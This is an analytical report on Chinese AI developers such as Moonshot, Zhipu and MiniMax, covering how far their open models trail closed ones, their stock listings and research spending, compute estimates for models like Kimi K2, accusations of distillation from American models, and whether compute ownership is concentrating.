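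K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. There was no new pretraining run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index, above every closed model except Opus 5.5, which had 58. Its output costs $10 per million tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5.

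### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, simply because time had passed. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

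Moonshot's latest model, K3, was 95 days behind the frontier at its release, compared with 130 days for R1, the model that had caused the panic. The gap hasn't narrowed steadily, though, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024.

Other measures give a slightly wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate the open models' ability. The makers of closed models may also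 have better ones they have not released.

Raschka's three-month figure applies only to Moonshot, which had the best open model. The other three companies are further behind. If Step 5 Preview was about as good as K3, as its Intelligence Index ranking suggests, it was roughly five months behind the closed models when it was released.

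## Who paid for the survivors, and is compute concentrating?

Investors paid for nearly all of the survivors' research. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of serving customers) equaled 12% of its research spending, and MiniMax's equaled 7%. Shareholders supplied most of the rest, privately at first and then through the Hong Kong stock exchange. Both companies listed there in January 2026, ten months after Lee said nobody wanted to fund pioneer models.

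### The listings and the July share sales

Zhipu listed on 8 January at HK$116.20 a share. It raised HK$5.0 billion ($640 million), according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's English company name until it became Z.AI in mid-2026. MiniMax listed a day later at HK$165 a share. It offered about 25.4 million shares, worth HK$4.2 billion at that price before any extra allotment.

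MiniMax's shares closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). CnTechPost put the rise since the offering at about 235%, but measured from HK$165 it was 356%.

By July investors valued Zhipu and MiniMax very differently. On 13 July Zhipu completed a sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, almost 14 times its listing price, and raised HK$31.4 billion ($4.0 billion). MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) records a sale the next day of 35.6 million shares at HK$268, above the listing price but 64% below the March close. The sale raised HK$9.5 billion. Two days later MiniMax borrowed another HK$6.5 billion through convertible bonds, which pay no interest and fall due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335.

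The July prices valued Zhipu at roughly $95 billion and MiniMax at $12 billion, so Zhipu sold about 4% of the company, while MiniMax sold about 10% for less than a third as much money. Zhipu's valuation was more than 300 times its annualized first-half revenue, so its funding depends heavily on shareholders' expectations for later models, though it already has the cash from July. At early 2026 spending rates, that sale alone would pay for about six years of Zhipu's research, and MiniMax's two July deals would pay for a little over three years of its own, but neither company's research spending has stayed at one rate for long.

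Zhipu wants to list in Shanghai as well. In June its board proposed issuing new shares on the Sci-Tech Board, Shanghai's market for technology companies. The new shares would make up 2% to 8% of the enlarged company. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) assigns 12 billion of the planned 15 billion yuan to foundation models, nearly four times what Zhipu spent on all research in 2025. The company warned that the sale might not go ahead.

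Moonshot and StepFun have raised money privately. Moonshot's valuation rose from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $4.3 billion after a $500 million round that December, and to about $50 billion in 2026. In September 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in January 2026, with Shanghai state funds among the investors, and raised more in May. Neither company has published accounts like Zhipu's and MiniMax's, so the figures below cover only half of the survivors.

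### Research spending against revenue

Zhipu spent 3,180 million yuan on research and development in 2025, about 4.4 times its revenue of 724 million. The table gives this ratio for Zhipu and MiniMax, using their results announcements and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research spending | Research ÷ revenue | Gross profit as share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
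| Zhipu, 2024 | 312m yuan | 2,195m yuan | 7.0 | 8% |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724m yuan | 3,180m yuan | 4.4 | 9% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954m yuan | 2,131m yuan | 2.2 | 12% |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $30.5m | $189.0m | 6.2 | 2% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79.0m | $252.8m | 3.2 | 8% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $116.6m | $296.9m | 2.5 | 7% |

The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than spending, though both companies were spending more than ever. Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2026 rose 33.6% from a year earlier, though a Reuters report by Mo and Baptista gives 36.6%. MiniMax's rose 139%.

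Comparing the first half of 2026 with all of 2025 can mislead, because Zhipu earned only about a quarter of its 2025 revenue in the first six months, when its ratio of research spending to revenue was 8.4. Subtracting that half from the full year gives a ratio of 3.0 for the second half of 2025, which fell to 2.2 in the first half of 2026. By the same calculation, MiniMax's ratio fell only from 2.6 to 2.5. Its revenue more than doubled between those two halves, but so did its research spending, which left it hardly any closer to paying for its own research.

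Gross profit is a harsher test than revenue because it subtracts the cost of serving models. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 56% in 2024 to 26% in the first half of 2026 as it moved from installing models for clients to selling access online. But Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows the online business improving from a small gross loss to a margin of 24.6% within a year. MiniMax's overall gross margin fell from 25.4% in 2025 to 17.9%.

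Reported net losses are a poor guide to research spending. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, but $1.59 billion of that came from revaluing investors' preferred shares as the company's value rose. Excluding this and two smaller items, the loss was $251 million.

Banks and suppliers also helped. Zhipu's bank loans more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 2.2 billion yuan. At the end of June it owed 1.4 billion yuan for computing services, about twice the December figure. Yet its advance payments, mostly for computing, had also risen from 116 million yuan to 1.2 billion, probably because it was worried about getting enough capacity.

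### How much of the research bill is compute?

Most of MiniMax's research spending goes to compute. *Financial Information*, a chapter of the company's pre-listing document, puts cloud services for training at $140.6 million in 2024, or 74% of research spending. In the first nine months of 2025, they cost $142.4 million, or 79%. Research staff accounted for 16%, not counting share-based pay.

Zhipu's results announcements do not break down its research spending, but they do give the company's total pay bill. It was 482 million yuan in the first half of 2026, including sales staff and share awards. Even if all of that had gone to researchers, 77% of the research budget would have been spent on something else, most likely compute.

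Z.AI also reported that each yuan spent on compute, including both training and serving, brought in about 14 times as much online revenue as a year earlier. That revenue had grown 28-fold, so the company's total compute spending must have roughly doubled.

These bills are far larger than the training costs that became famous in early 2025. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure for V3 by pricing about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Zhipu spent nearly 80 times as much, about $440 million, on research in 2025, including salaries and experiments. MiniMax spent about $535,000 on rented chips for M1's reinforcement learning, less than 0.4% of what it paid for training compute in the first nine months of 2025.

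Most of the gap comes from work other than the final training run. A laboratory has to pay for small-scale tests to choose the design for that run. It also abandons some runs, trains models of several sizes and does post-training. MiniMax trains video, speech and music models as well.

### Estimating the compute behind Kimi K2

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

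Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate leaves out some of the attention computation, all post-training and every experiment before the final run. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's efficiency and assumed GPU rental price, K2's final run would have cost about $5 million.

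The estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, is almost the same. It has 18 billion active parameters and a pretraining corpus of about 30 trillion tokens, so one pass through the corpus takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's K3 is larger and needed about 10²⁵ operations if it was trained on only as much text as K2.

American companies were already using far more compute than this in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in the same month as K2, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 170 times K2's pretraining. The comparison is uneven because Grok 4's figure includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, but post-training could not plausibly account for a difference that large. K2 took little compute by the standards of leading American models, though Moonshot still needed a whole research organisation to produce it.

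### Did the survivors borrow the expensive part?

The low cost of these runs may be partly due to the use of other companies' models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had made a similar accusation against Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek in February, alleging about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusations are true, American companies bore part of the cost of training the survivors' models.

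*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models to build competitors. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

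The accounts fit the second view somewhat better. Distillation mainly supplies examples for post-training, so a developer still has to pretrain a model that can learn from them. MiniMax probably wouldn't have spent $142 million on training compute in nine months if copying answers had been enough. But the accounts can't show how much more compute MiniMax would have needed without Claude's answers, or how much worse its models would have been.

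Zhipu describes a different source of data, in which one of its models writes solutions, another tests them, and only work that passes goes into training. For GLM-5.3, it kept the design and size of GLM-5.2 and spent a month on more post-training, which raised the rate of completed tasks on its own coding test by more than 50%. This suggests a company can make large gains after pretraining with data it generates itself, though Zhipu chose and ran the test, and the result doesn't rule out distillation.

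Dependence on American models would also limit what we can learn from the survivors' progress. A company that learns from the leader's outputs can stay close behind for little money, but it cannot easily overtake the leader and would slow down if the leader managed to cut off access.

### Is compute concentrating?

The forecast that large-scale pretraining would shrink to a handful of companies could be about how many companies train such models, who owns the chips, who provides the money or who has the best models. The evidence differs for each.

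Many Chinese companies still pretrain models, including four of the six tigers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The delivery company Meituan joined them in September 2025 by releasing LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters. But Meituan could fund the work from an existing business, which none of the tigers had. Starting a new independent laboratory may well have become harder even though the total number of developers stayed high.

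Ownership of chips is much more concentrated. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year, which is 40 times Zhipu's research budget for 2025. Tencent's capital spending was 76.8 billion yuan in 2024, and the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned 160 billion for 2026. Not all of this money goes to AI chips, but Zhipu's entire capital spending in 2025 was 75 million yuan, down 84% because the company switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service.

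The pattern extends beyond China. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that companies' share of total computing performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. The United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose theirs.

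MiniMax rented a growing share of its computing power from Alibaba, which owned 13.66% of the company before the listing. It bought $10.0 million of cloud services from Alibaba in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. Those purchases equaled about 6% of MiniMax's total cloud costs for training and serving models in 2024 and 32% in the 2025 period. The two companies expected the purchases to keep growing and proposed a ceiling of $115 million for 2026. MiniMax still bought two-thirds of its cloud services from other suppliers. Alibaba was also a small customer, buying $233,009 of access to MiniMax's models in those nine months, and its Qwen models compete with MiniMax's.

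Renting is riskier when chips are scarce. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and extended the ban to the H800 a year later, though it has changed the rules several times since. In January 2025 it also put Zhipu on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company American technology. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3 came out in July, which suggests that it too was short of capacity.

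Zhipu now serves its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and reported that its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. The chips' limited memory and bandwidth make very long texts difficult to process, so its engineers wrote software that does extra computation to save bandwidth and passes more data between chips to save memory. Zhipu says the chips have become about as cost-effective as imported ones for running models on coding tasks, but it did not report moving its frontier pretraining to them.

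The shortage has also helped Zhipu as a seller. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and August 2026, while use of its platform grew more than 40-fold.

Capital is less concentrated than chips. Tencent has invested in all four survivors and Alibaba in at least three. Alibaba disclosed a stake of about 36% in Moonshot in 2024, which later rounds have presumably diluted. The Hong Kong listings gave Zhipu and MiniMax another source of money, and the buyers in Zhipu's July sale had to be independent of the company. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) treats Zhipu's results as evidence that the industry needs a lot of capital and is growing fast. Much of the new money will go to data centre owners, because the startups rent their compute from them.

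Capability has followed chip ownership least closely. Alibaba and Tencent have far more money for chips than Moonshot, but Moonshot makes the best open model, which was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. This may be partly because of distillation, and partly because later developers can copy published methods and avoid the leaders' failed experiments. The four survivors have shown that a company can get within months of the frontier using rented chips, but only while someone will rent to it and investors will pay for it.
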